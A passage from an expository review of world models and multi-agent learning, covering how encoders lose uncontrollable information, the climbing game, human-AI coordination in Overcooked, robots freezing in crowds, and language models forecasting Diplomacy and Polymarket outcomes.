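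Byrd and colleagues tested this by adding coloured rectangles at the edges of the image. With two rectangles, a simulated arm reached its target in 48% of attempts, compared with 10% and 7% for two similar models without the division. But the division lowered the success rate when there were no rectangles, to 61% compared with 86% for the simplest model. They also acknowledge that their method cannot capture things that interfere directly with the task, such as an object that hides it from view. If the 64 uncontrollable numbers encoded a passer-by, the robot would represent the person and still plan as if the corridor were empty, because its designers built the planner that way.

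An earlier method, Denoised MDP (2022), recognised all four cases but defined useful information as information that is both controllable and related to reward. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) criticises it for tending to overlook factors that the agent can't control but that might still affect the reward.

Other designers have made room for such factors. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method gives priority to controllable features, but it also trains the latent vector to predict reward, which should bring in uncontrollable features that affect reward. Their tests included background robots that looked like the agent's own but did not obey it, which they compared to other cars on a road. Unlike other cars, however, these robots were safe to ignore, so good results on such a test are no evidence that the method would cope with traffic.

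*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) gives each of the four cases its own share of the latent vector and predicts the reward from the two relevant shares, one of which covers what the agent cannot control. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, this raised the average score on ten familiar tasks from 0.175 to 0.199. On variants with a new background, object or maze, the average rose from 0.246 to 0.307. In entirely new environments, neither the original model nor the new one did meaningfully better than chance. These averages do not isolate the contribution of the uncontrollable but relevant share.

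### A patch that changes at random

Pendharkar's June 2026 study tests the hard case directly. Its main environment produces grey images of 12 × 12 pixels. A 3 × 3 patch in one corner shows a single bit, against a background of wave patterns whose motion is completely predictable. In the hard case, the bit takes a random new value at each step, whatever the agent does, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if its action matches the bit and 0 otherwise. The patch is visible, so the best policy is to match the bit it shows. An agent that could not see the patch would be right half the time.

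Pendharkar trained identical encoders with six objectives, and a seventh with the correct bit supplied as a label. Each learned from 20,000 recorded steps, and he repeated each training run three times. To test whether an encoder had kept the bit, he trained a linear classifier to read it from the latent vector. A score of 0.50 means the classifier was guessing, and he counted the bit as kept if the score was 0.75 or higher. He varied whether the agent could control the bit and whether the bit affected the reward, and got the following average scores.

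| Training objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw the image | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA, given the action | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA, based on controllability | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Recover the action, mostly correct actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
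| JEPA with reward | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Correct labels supplied | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without reward, none of the JEPA versions kept the bit in the hard case. The objective that recovers the agent's actions kept it when the recordings came from an agent that usually took the correct action, because the action then revealed the bit. With random actions, its score fell to 0.52. Similarly, this objective would presumably keep a passer-by when trained on recordings of a careful driver, but not on recordings of a driver acting at random.

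A measure of how many independent directions the latent vectors used stayed between 38 and 42, so the encoders still carried plenty of information about the background and had not failed in general. They also had enough space for the bit, which a single number could have held. When Pendharkar increased the latent vector from 16 numbers to 1,024, JEPA's score rose only from 0.51 to 0.56.

Training the encoder to predict the reward for an action made it keep the bit whenever it was relevant, because the prediction required it, and lose the bit whenever it was not. With rewards attached to 1% of the recorded steps, the score was 0.72. It passed the threshold with 2%, or 400 steps, where it was 0.77, and reached 1.00 with 5%. Training the encoder to redraw the image also preserved the bit, but it preserved everything else too.

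A second environment, a small gridworld, gave similar results in the hard case, with scores of 0.51 for JEPA and 1.00 with reward. Two of the objectives that use actions did slightly better there, at about 0.6, but their scores varied a lot between runs.

### What the patch can and cannot tell us about people

A third environment provides some of the cleanest evidence for part of the simplification hypothesis. Pendharkar varied how often the bit kept its value without changing its importance to the reward. JEPA kept the bit perfectly when it never changed (1.00) and mostly lost it when it was random (0.61). The bit was equally useful and equally easy to see in both cases, so JEPA sensibly discarding information it didn't need cannot explain the difference.

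The table also shows that JEPA lost the bit even when the agent controlled it, including in the version that received the action and so had what it needed to predict the next value. Unpredictability therefore cannot fully explain the loss. Perhaps the moving background offered enough to predict, and nothing in the objective favored encoding a small patch in the corner. The version based on controllability did little better. Its average of 0.67 comes from one run that kept the bit perfectly and two that were close to chance.

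More importantly, an encoder trained without reward gets no information about what matters for the task. The omission comes from the designers' choice of objective, and it disappears once a few hundred rewards are available. The study is therefore weak evidence that an agent trained to do a task would discard what the task depends on. It is more of a warning about a common way of building agents, in which engineers train an encoder on large amounts of video without rewards and only later use it for control.

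Gridworlds and 12 × 12 images can prove that such a failure exists and help isolate its cause, but they can't show how often it happens in large models trained on natural video. Pendharkar doesn't claim otherwise, and he tested no large pretrained models or robots. The study measured what encoders kept, not how agents acted, so it doesn't show whether plans turned out worse than they looked.

People are also more predictable than random bits over short intervals. Suppose a robot's camera takes ten pictures a second and a passer-by stays in view for five seconds on average. The chance that the person is still there in the next picture is about 98%, so training an encoder on such short steps would favor keeping information about people much more than information about random bits. But the robot cannot predict who will be in the corridor a minute from now. A random bit in a corner does not test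 how an encoder handles something that is predictable over short intervals but not long ones, and it does not react to the agent as a person might.

### Uncontrollable things can be easier to learn

Lack of control can make learning easier, though the hypothesis treats it as a difficulty. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, study agents that must keep track of things they cannot influence, such as share prices or the flow of rainwater into a reservoir. A dam operator decides how much water to release. Tomorrow's water level is today's level plus the inflow minus the release, so the operator only has to learn how the inflow behaves.

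An agent has to try an action to learn its effects, possibly in many situations. But the operator can learn about the inflow by watching it, because the rain falls whatever the operator does. Each day's inflow is equally informative about every water level and every release, so Maran and colleagues' algorithms need no deliberate exploration.

They measure the benefit by regret, the total reward an agent loses while it is still learning. For an agent that learns over K episodes of H steps each, the main term in the upper limit on regret falls from

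H² √(S_x S_e A K) to H² √(S_x K),

leaving out logarithmic factors. S_x and S_e are the numbers of exogenous and controllable states, and A is the number of actions. With 20 water levels and 5 possible releases, the limit becomes √(20 × 5) = 10 times smaller. This assumes the agent already knows how the controllable part works.

This kind of agent keeps the variables that the hypothesis would lead us to expect it to drop, but its designers told it which variables were exogenous and built it to learn them. The advantage also depends on the agent not affecting those variables. Maran and colleagues discuss a small investor, whose trades hardly move the market. They add that a model can sometimes represent a larger trader's effect on prices as a change to the reward. Neither ignoring the agent's effect nor representing it in the reward would work when a colleague changes her route because of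 the robot.

### What a capable agent can still miss

Richens and colleagues' theorem applies to any agent that is good enough, whatever its training method. It limits the error in an observer's estimate of a transition probability P to √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))), where n is the goal depth and δ is the failure rate.

The either-or goals that the observer offers work like bets. Suppose the agent has to enter corridor A ten times and can choose either the goal of meeting people on at most k of those trips or the goal of meeting people on more than k. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely. By changing k and noting where the agent switches goals, the observer learns roughly how many of the trips the agent expects to meet people on, and so its estimate of P.

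For δ = 0.1 and n = 11, the limit on the error is about 0.24 for an event with probability 0.5 and about 0.047 for an event with probability 0.01. The second figure is nearly five times the probability itself. To rule out an agent that treats the event as impossible, the limit has to be smaller than P, which requires

n − 1 > 2(1 − P) / (P(1 − δ)).

| True probability P | Limit on the error at n = 11 | Goal depth needed to rule out an estimate of zero |
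|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.047 | 222 |
| 0.001 | 0.015 | 2,222 |

The required depth grows roughly as 2/P, so an agent can be good at long tasks and still overlook something that happens once in a thousand attempts. The failure rate in the theorem also counts all failures equally. If someone steps in front of the robot once in a thousand trips, its success rate barely changes, even if the injury matters far more than delivering coffee late.

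The theorem covers agents that are skilled at pursuing a wide range of goals, including goals specifically about the people in corridor A. A robot that only delivers coffee never has to bet on how often it will meet them. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next step can be optimal without revealing anything about the transition probabilities. They also stress that the theorem shows the information is present in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

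An agent with a fixed routine can manage with an even smaller model. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hidden switch that an agent can either reset at random or hold in place, while it receives unreliable readings of the switch's position. An agent free to hold the switch for as long as it likes could reach infinitely many degrees of confidence about the position, but a controller that never holds it more than twice before resetting reaches only a few. A model of that controller and the switch together can therefore be small and predict perfectly, but it cannot predict what would happen if the controller held the switch ten times. Similarly, a robot that has always taken corridor B may predict its own experience very well with no model of the people in corridor A, because it never goes there and not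 because they are hard to predict or control.

The assumptions about the environment are restrictive too. Richens and colleagues require full observation, fixed probabilities, and that the agent can reach every state from any other, which excludes dead ends such as a flat tyre without a spare. In a small experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they relaxed the demands on the agent, not those on the environment. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

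*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* covers partial observation and random behaviour, but it requires a failure rate below one half, since otherwise an agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin could qualify. The guarantee also becomes much weaker. For δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 11, the limit on the error rises from 0.24 to about 0.59 for an event with probability 0.5, and from 0.047 to about 0.36 for one with probability 0.01, so an agent could be badly wrong about either.

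The result for partly hidden worlds holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. The agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has done so, and has to understand the probabilities to choose the better bet. If the goals referred only to what the agent could observe, an agent that saw nothing useful could be optimal without a model of the world. The result therefore does not prove that a capable agent must represent other people's hidden intentions.

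### When the other people learn

Both versions of the theorem require the probabilities to stay fixed, but they change when people learn. The bet about ten trips down corridor A makes sense only if each trip repeats the same experiment.

Suppose that staff gradually learn to avoid the robot, so that over a month the probability of a blockage in A falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.2. The robot averages its records and gets 0.35. B is the better choice when the probability is above 0.3, so the robot switches to B. But the probability is now 0.2, at which A takes 14 seconds on average and B takes 16, so the robot should have stayed with A. Once it has left, staff may return to A, and its new estimate will also be out of date. More data of the same kind would not help, because the robot is averaging over conditions that no longer exist.

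In principle, including everything the other people remember in the state would make the probabilities constant again. If a colleague chooses her route based on her last ten encounters with the robot, each either pleasant or annoying, her memory has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. For 20 such colleagues there are 2²⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁶⁰, and the robot cannot see any of them directly. The theorem would apply to an agent that could achieve goals across all those states, but no robot could visit more than a tiny fraction of them.

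## What happens when learning agents ignore other learners and people?

A robot cannot track everything the agents around it remember, but it can still learn by trial and error which corridor is faster. In independent learning, each agent learns this way, using an algorithm designed for a single agent and treating all other agents as part of its environment. It may see the others and react to them as it would to any moving obstacle, but it has no separate model of how they choose or learn.

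### Why the environment shifts

The results of an agent's action depend on what the others do, so an independent learner in effect learns the average result over their possible actions. If the others follow a fixed policy, this average is fixed too, and the agent has an ordinary single-agent problem. If they are learning, the average shifts, as it did for the robot whose colleagues learned to avoid it.

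When every agent is learning, each can make what the others have learned out of date. Suppose two delivery robots keep blocking each other in corridor A. Each learns that A is slow and switches to B, where they block each other again. What they learned about A is now wrong, because A is empty.

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts learning algorithms into five categories by how they deal with this problem. The right-hand column applies the categories to the robot and the staff who share its building.

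| Category | What the agent assumes about others | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Their behaviour does not change | Average all its past trips through A |
| Forget | Their behaviour changes, so old experience misleads | Give more weight to recent trips |
| Respond to a target | They are of a known type | Plan for staff who always try to avoid it |
| Learn a model | Their strategy can be learned, and relearned if it changes | Work out that staff use A before lunch |
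| Theory of mind | They are reasoning about the agent too | Expect staff to use B because they expect the robot in A |

The order reflects how complex the assumptions are, and a more complex method does not always work better.

An agent that "ignores" others in this sense may still store a lot of information about them. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues put fictitious play in this category. It counts how often an opponent has taken each action and responds to those frequencies, but it treats the opponent's strategy as fixed. They illustrate the danger with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Against an opponent who defects at random three-quarters of the time, the agent correctly learns to defect. If the opponent then switches to tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, defecting is no longer the best policy.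 With typical rewards of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, the agent now earns 1 per round when it could earn 3.

### The climbing game

Ignoring a partner can lead to a poor result even when both agents have the same goal. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) showed this with the "climbing game". Players A and B each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the reward in the table.

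| | B plays b0 | B plays b1 | B plays b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays a0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| A plays a1 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| A plays a2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

An independent learner keeps an estimate Q(a) of the value of each of its own actions. After taking action a and receiving reward r, it makes the update

Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ(r − Q(a)),

where λ is the learning rate. The partner's action does not appear, so Q(a) moves towards the average reward for a, given whatever the partner has been doing.

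The best joint action is (a0, b0), worth 11. But both agents begin by exploring, which means trying actions more or less at random. If B picks each action a third of the time, A's average rewards are:

- a0: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 ≈ −6.3
- a1: (−30 + 7 + 0) / 3 ≈ −7.7
- a2: (0 + 6 + 5) / 3 ≈ 3.7

A therefore comes to prefer a2. B's averages are −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, so B comes to prefer b2, and each gets 5. Action a0 looks bad because its average includes the penalties from B's random moves. Researchers call this problem relative overgeneralization.

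The agents then improve a little. Once A mostly plays a2, B learns that b1 earns 6 and switches to it. This happens only when A rarely explores, because b1 looks worse than b2 if A plays other actions more than 8% of the time, choosing equally between them. A then learns that a1 earns 7 and switches too. In Claus and Boutilier's simulation, the learners followed this path to (a1, b1) and stayed there.

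Neither agent can do better by changing its action alone. If one tries its half of the best joint action, (a0, b0), while the other stays put, both lose 30. If B plays only b0 and b1, a0 is A's best choice only when B plays b0 more than 77% of the time. The agents therefore could not find the best joint action, though if they had started there, they would have had no reason to leave, even if each explored as much as a third of the time.

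Claus and Boutilier also tested learners that observe their partner's actions and learn a separate value for each joint action. Such a learner can learn that (a0, b0) is worth 11, but it performed much like an independent learner. It chose between its own actions by averaging over the partner's past behaviour, which gives roughly the same values. These learners represented their partner and the best outcome, but their plans left out the possibility that the partner would change its behaviour to match theirs. In a similar game, learners reached the best outcome when they gave extra weight to what an action could earn if the partner cooperated.

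Newer methods have the same weakness. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues ran nine methods on 25 rounds of the climbing game, where the highest possible total is 275. None averaged more than 195, and four scored exactly 175, or 7 per round, in every run. Six of the nine used information about all the agents during training, so independent learning alone cannot explain the failure. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) addresses this failure by limiting how much bad results count against an action, which resembles Claus and Boutilier's remedy.

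### Why independent learning often works

Independent learning nevertheless does well on many standard tests of teamwork. The best-known example uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far a policy moves in each update. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and let  be an estimate of how much better the action is than the policy's average. PPO maximises the average of

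min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â),

where "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit. With ε = 0.2, the algorithm gains nothing by making a good action more than 20% likelier in one update. In independent PPO, each agent learns in this way from its own observations.

In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested independent PPO in battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, where a team of agents fights units controlled by the game's built-in AI. On one of the hardest maps, independent PPO won 80% of battles. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), which uses information about the whole battle during training, had won none in an earlier test. Independent PPO performed badly without clipping, and slower learning did not make up for its absence. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues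 suggest that clipping reduces some of the problems caused by a shifting environment.

With better tuning, MAPPO caught up with independent PPO. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu et al., 2021) compared the two on 23 StarCraft maps. Independent PPO won more than 80% of battles on 22 of them, and on most maps it was about as good as MAPPO. The table shows median win rates on four difficult maps for both methods and for QMix, a popular method that, like MAPPO, trains the agents jointly.

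| Battle | Independent PPO | MAPPO | QMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 87.5% | 89.1% | 75.8% |
| "Corridor" map | 98.4% | 100% | 84.4% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 84.4% | 88.3% | 9.4% |
| 27 marines against 30 | 69.5% | 93.8% | 39.1% |

The gap between the two versions of PPO is largest in the battle with the most agents. In the card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own and must give each other hints, the gap is also larger with five players than with two. With two players, independent PPO averaged 24.0 points out of 25 and MAPPO averaged 23.9. With five, independent PPO averaged 20.8 and MAPPO averaged 23.0.

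Papoudakis and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated warehouse, where robots fetch shelves through narrow passages and see only the squares next to them. With two robots, independent PPO scored 20.2 and MAPPO 21.2, which was not a statistically significant difference. With four robots in a warehouse of the same size, the scores were 31.8 and 49.4. They attribute differences like this to traffic in the passages, where two robots rarely get stuck but four have to coordinate.

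Some features of these benchmarks make other agents unusually easy to ignore. All teammates receive the same reward, so none has a reason to work against the others. In the StarCraft battles and Hanabi, teammates also share one neural network, so each agent's partners learn exactly what it learns. The enemy in StarCraft never learns. Agents also play the final test with the partners they trained with, after everyone's behaviour has largely settled.

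The tasks may also need less coordination than they seem to. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that independent PPO suffers from relative overgeneralization in a hunting game that penalises agents for attacking alone. They suggest that StarCraft avoids the problem because its battles take many moves, which may break a hard joint decision into a series of easier ones. The original StarCraft scenarios also contain little randomness. *SMACv2* (2022) describes a test in which agents that saw only the time and their own identity number could still win battles in some scenarios, so they must have been following a memorised sequence of moves.

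The success of independent PPO is therefore good evidence that an agent often does not need a model of its partners once they have become predictable. It provides little evidence about whether agents leave what they cannot handle out of their plans, because the designers decided in advance that each agent would learn alone.

### Partners who are not copies

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested how well agents trained by self-play, meaning with copies of themselves, would work with people. Self-play had already produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that expects perfect play can only benefit from an opponent's mistake, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players. In one of the paper's examples, the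 agent makes a move that will earn 8 if its partner replies perfectly, but the partner replies badly and they earn 1, the worst possible result.

Their experiment used a simple version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for a shared reward of 20. Some of the five kitchens were so cramped that the cooks easily collided, and others required them to divide the work. For each kitchen, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people and used half to train a neural network to imitate human play. They then trained an agent to cooperate with this imitation. They used the other half of the games to train a second imitation, which took the place of a person in simulated tests.

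The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the simulated person. They often struggled to match even the network that imitated people. Agents trained in a small group of AI partners had the same problem. The agent trained with an imitation of a person did much better than either kind.

The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and about the same as the better one in the other two. Overall, it scored significantly higher than both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the group-trained agent (p < 0.01). This analysis left out 41 games in which people mainly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

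The self-play agents had learned to rely on habits that people did not share. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited there for a person who was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen their play usually depended on everyone moving in the same direction for a given part of the task, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. Carroll and colleagues also found that the self-play agents' policies were poor predictors of what people would do. Some people learned to work around the agents' habits, which may explain why the gap was smaller with real people than in simulation.

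These agents acted as if their partner were another copy of themselves, the partner they could handle best, rather than as if it were absent. But they had never played with a person, so a lack of information is enough to explain the mistake. Even a crude model of human players, trained on a few games, helped.

Another part of the experiment shows that a model of the partner can also do harm. Carroll and colleagues built a planner that worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, took one step and planned again. It did well with a copy of itself but badly with the simulated person, partly because its plans assumed a much faster partner. It did better when it had an exact model of the simulated person. When its model was the other imitation, which was similar but not identical, it got stuck in loops and did much worse.

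Another explanation Carroll and colleagues considered was that the human model might have helped only by exposing the agent to more varied situations. To test this, they proposed training one self-play agent on many kitchens, which Jha, Carvalho and colleagues did in 2025. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), this was enough to make self-play agents work better with unfamiliar people. Part of the failure in 2019 therefore came from training in a single kitchen.

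Coordination with unfamiliar partners was already improving. In the ring-shaped kitchen, an agent from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) did better with people than an expert human partner did. But training in many environments does not fully solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested agents in a game where two players must meet at one of two goals. Self-play agents trained on many layouts coped with new goal locations but did worse with unfamiliar partners, because each pair had developed its own conventions. When both the locations and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

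In a November 2026 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, 73 people each played with six types of agent in two *Overcooked* kitchens. The more broadly trained agent earned the highest average score, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of its rivals had. Participants also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. It had learned to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does, and it could predict people's movements better than chance. However, its internal representation mainly captured a partner's skill rather than what the partner intended to do next. *Overcooked* is also a small game in which both players want the same thing, so this result does not show that the agent can cope with people whose goals differ from its own.

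### Robots that freeze in crowds

A robot moving through a crowd can predict people carefully and still leave out something important. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes the "freezing robot problem," in which the surroundings become so complex that the planner judges every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours.

One cause is uncertainty about where people will be, which grows the further ahead the robot predicts. Suppose two people are walking towards it in a corridor 3 metres wide. If the robot has to allow a band 1.5 metres wide for each of them, the two bands can fill the corridor and leave no safe path.

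Better predictions of each person's path would not fully solve this. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot without a model of cooperation may freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone will go. Suppose the two people are each 60 centimetres wide, with a 60-centimetre gap between them and another between each person and the nearest wall. A robot 70 centimetres wide does not fit through any of the gaps. But if each person moves 10 centimetres towards the nearest wall, as people often do when someone approaches, the middle gap grows to 80 centimetres and the robot can pass.

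The planner models the people but not how they would respond to the robot. Because their response would help, leaving it out makes the robot's plans look worse than they are. An agent that ignores others can therefore be too cautious as well as too bold.

Assuming that people will always make way would be dangerous too, especially for a vehicle on a road. The robot needs to know how likely they are to move and what to do if they don't. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues built a planner that predicts how people and the robot will avoid each other, and tested the case for cooperation in 488 runs through dense crowds. *Frozone*, a 2020 method, instead steers a robot away from places where it might freeze. It made freezing less common, but its designers concluded that they could not eliminate it without people's cooperation.

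Designers have a practical reason to leave cooperation out. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, points out that modelling people and the robot independently makes planning manageable, but also makes the robot prone to being too cautious or too aggressive. Planning for them jointly by sampling possible movements can take on the order of 2^(2nT) samples, where n is the number of agents and T is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. For five agents and three steps, this is 2³⁰, or about a billion. This difficulty helps explain the omission, as the simplification hypothesis would predict, but the designers, not the robot, chose to leave cooperation out.

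## Can language models predict a world in which others also act?

Large language models learn from a large amount of text about people, so their training includes other actors, which planners that assumed a static world left out. A language model can also serve as a world model for an agent. The agent describes its situation and a proposed action in words, and the language model writes a prediction of what will happen next.

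Language models can predict a world well when nobody else is acting in it. *From Word to World* (2025) fine-tuned a language model (trained it further) to predict events in three text-based worlds, including the household ALFWorld. It reports consistency ratios of 96%, 91% and 92%, which measure how well plans made inside the model carry over to the actual environment. In October 2026, Ni and colleagues tested whether language models can do the same when other people are also making decisions.

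### With and without the others' orders

Their first test uses records of Diplomacy, in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. The researchers chose games in which the players could not message each other, and kept the 99.7% that a program applying the game's rules could reproduce exactly from the recorded orders.

In Task J (for "joint"), the language model receives the current board and every player's orders and has to write out the next board, which only requires applying the rules. In Task S, it receives the board and the orders of one player, the agent, so it also has to predict what the other six will do.

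Ni and colleagues tested GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna without extra training. They also fine-tuned two much smaller open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, on 20,000 examples. The table shows the percentage of boards each model predicted exactly. In "Movement" phases, units move and fight, and the players' orders interact. In the other phases, players withdraw beaten units or add and remove units, and one player's orders rarely affect another's.

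| Forecaster | Task J, all phases | Task S, all phases | Task S, movement | Task S, other phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 65.1 | 20.8 | 1.8 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 59.7 | 20.1 | 1.6 | 38.8 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.5 | 7.5 | 1.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 29.1 | 6.7 | 1.0 | 12.5 |
| Baseline: every known order succeeds | 51.1 | 7.7 | 1.9 | 13.6 |

The baseline in the last row moves each unit to where its player ordered it. In Task S it is given only the agent's orders, so it leaves everyone else's units where they are. No language model did better than this baseline in movement phases.

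The models can learn the rules. With 320,000 training examples, Qwen3-1.7B correctly predicted 88.4% of boards in Task J, and its score on movement phases rose from 23.6% to 77.0%. In Task S, the same extra training raised its score on movement phases only from 1.6% to 1.9%. Qwen3-8B also scored 1.9% with that much data.

The second test uses Polymarket, where people bet on future events by trading shares. The model has to predict whether a price will fall, stay the same or rise over the next hour. Knowing the other traders' orders helped less than in the first test. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 60.2% to 65.5% and GPT-6-Sol's from 48.5% to 54.6%. One reason is that the agent had often placed an order large enough to move the price by itself. In those cases, knowing the other orders raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 22 points when the agent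 had placed no order.

### Asking the model to predict the others first

A language model might know something about how people play but not use it when asked only for the next board. Ni and colleagues therefore asked the models to write down what the others would do before predicting the outcome. In Diplomacy, this raised GPT-6-Sol's score from 7.5% to 11.9%. Its Polymarket score went up by about 4 points, to 52.6%. When the rules engine worked out the board from GPT-6-Sol's predicted orders, the Diplomacy score reached 17.1%, so some of its remaining errors came from misapplying the rules. Training Qwen3-8B to predict the others' actions before the outcome raised its score only from 20.8% to 22.9%.

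Any extra guidance may have helped GPT-6-Sol, so its improvement may not show that the model had knowledge it was not using. Three worked examples raised its Diplomacy score to 14.1% without any request to predict the other players, and showing it the previous phase raised the score to 11.9%. The improvement was also confined to the easier phases. In movement phases, the boards the engine computed from GPT-6-Sol's predicted orders were right only 0.1% of the time.

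Information about the other players' intentions helped the models little. In a separate set of games with negotiation, the researchers gave the models the messages the agent had sent and received. A fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B scored 18.3% without the messages and 18.2% with them. GPT-6-Sol scored 8.9% without them and 11.1% with them, but it also scored 10.2% when the researchers blanked out their text. This is weak evidence that the models cannot use such information, because players often lie in Diplomacy and 44% of the test cases contained no messages.

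### How well could anyone do?

At least some of the fall from 65.1% to 20.8% is due to the unpredictability of other people's choices, which would make even an ideal forecaster do worse in Task S. For example, if people block corridor A at random half the time, a forecaster that isn't told whether they are there will be wrong half the time about whether the corridor is blocked, even if it correctly advises the robot to use corridor B.

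Counting only exact board predictions as correct makes the fall look even larger. According to *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), each unit has an average of 26 valid orders. If the other players have 20 units and a forecaster predicts each order correctly with probability 0.9, independently, it gets all 20 right only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time. The chance of predicting the exact board is slightly higher, because different orders can lead to the same board.

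One baseline in the study helps show how much of the fall was avoidable. DipNet, a neural network introduced in *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), learned to imitate expert human players from records of their games. Ni and colleagues used it to predict the other players' orders, then computed the resulting board with the rules engine, so the baseline made no mistakes about the rules.

| Forecaster | Others' orders predicted correctly (%) | Exact boards, movement phases (%) |
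|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 45.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 30.7 | 1.8 |
| Each unit's most frequent order | 22.6 | 0.1 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 20.7 | 0.1 |

Over all phases, DipNet and the engine predicted 24.7% of boards exactly, only 4 points more than Qwen3-8B. After training on 320,000 examples, Qwen3-1.7B did slightly better than they did, at 25.4%. Most of the fall therefore occurs because human players are hard to predict, even for a specialised system that makes no mistakes about the rules. The Polymarket results support the same conclusion. Without the other traders' orders, the score of LightGBM, a conventional statistical model, fell from 68.8% to 61.4%, a slightly larger drop than for either Qwen model.

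The comparison between Qwen3-8B's 1.8% and the 1.9% for the baseline that leaves the others in place means very little. DipNet predicts far more orders correctly than any of the language models, yet scores only 0.1% on the same measure. The board does not change at all in 1% of movement phases, so a forecaster can get a few exact matches by assuming that almost nobody moves. One that tries to predict everyone's moves will nearly always get at least one wrong.

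A more lenient measure, which gives credit for each unit in the right place, still shows little success at anticipating others. Qwen3-8B scored 84.3 out of 100 in Task S, compared with 83.0 for the baseline and 81.5 for assuming the board would stay the same. The objection doesn't explain the results for individual orders either. GPT-6-Sol did slightly worse than always guessing a unit's most frequent order, and DipNet's score shows that people's orders can be predicted better than that.

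The language models had some disadvantages, though. They received no map or list of legal orders, the GPT-6 models ran at low reasoning effort, and DipNet had trained on far more human games. A version of Qwen3-1.7B predicted 36.1% of orders correctly when it was given the previous three phases, up from 29.6% without them, so some of the gap to DipNet is due to missing information.

### Plans that succeed only in imagination

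A forecast can be wrong about many details and still lead to a good decision, so the planning experiments are a better test of whether the errors matter. An agent controlled one country, and six copies of DipNet controlled the others. The agent also used DipNet to choose its orders. It succeeded if it had at least as many supply centres after 10 phases as at the start. In the actual game, it succeeded from 65.0% of 500 starting positions.

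Ni and colleagues then had the same agent play a version of the game simulated by a language model, which wrote out each new board. Afterwards they replayed the agent's orders in the actual game, where the opponents could respond to the true board.

| World model | Orders it received | Success inside the model (%) | Success when replayed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | The agent's only | 82.8 | 42.2 |
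| GPT-6-Sol | The agent's only | 83.6 | 39.8 |
| GPT-6-Luna | The agent's only | 61.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Everyone's | 55.6 | 50.6 |
| GPT-6-Sol | Everyone's | 41.0 | 41.4 |

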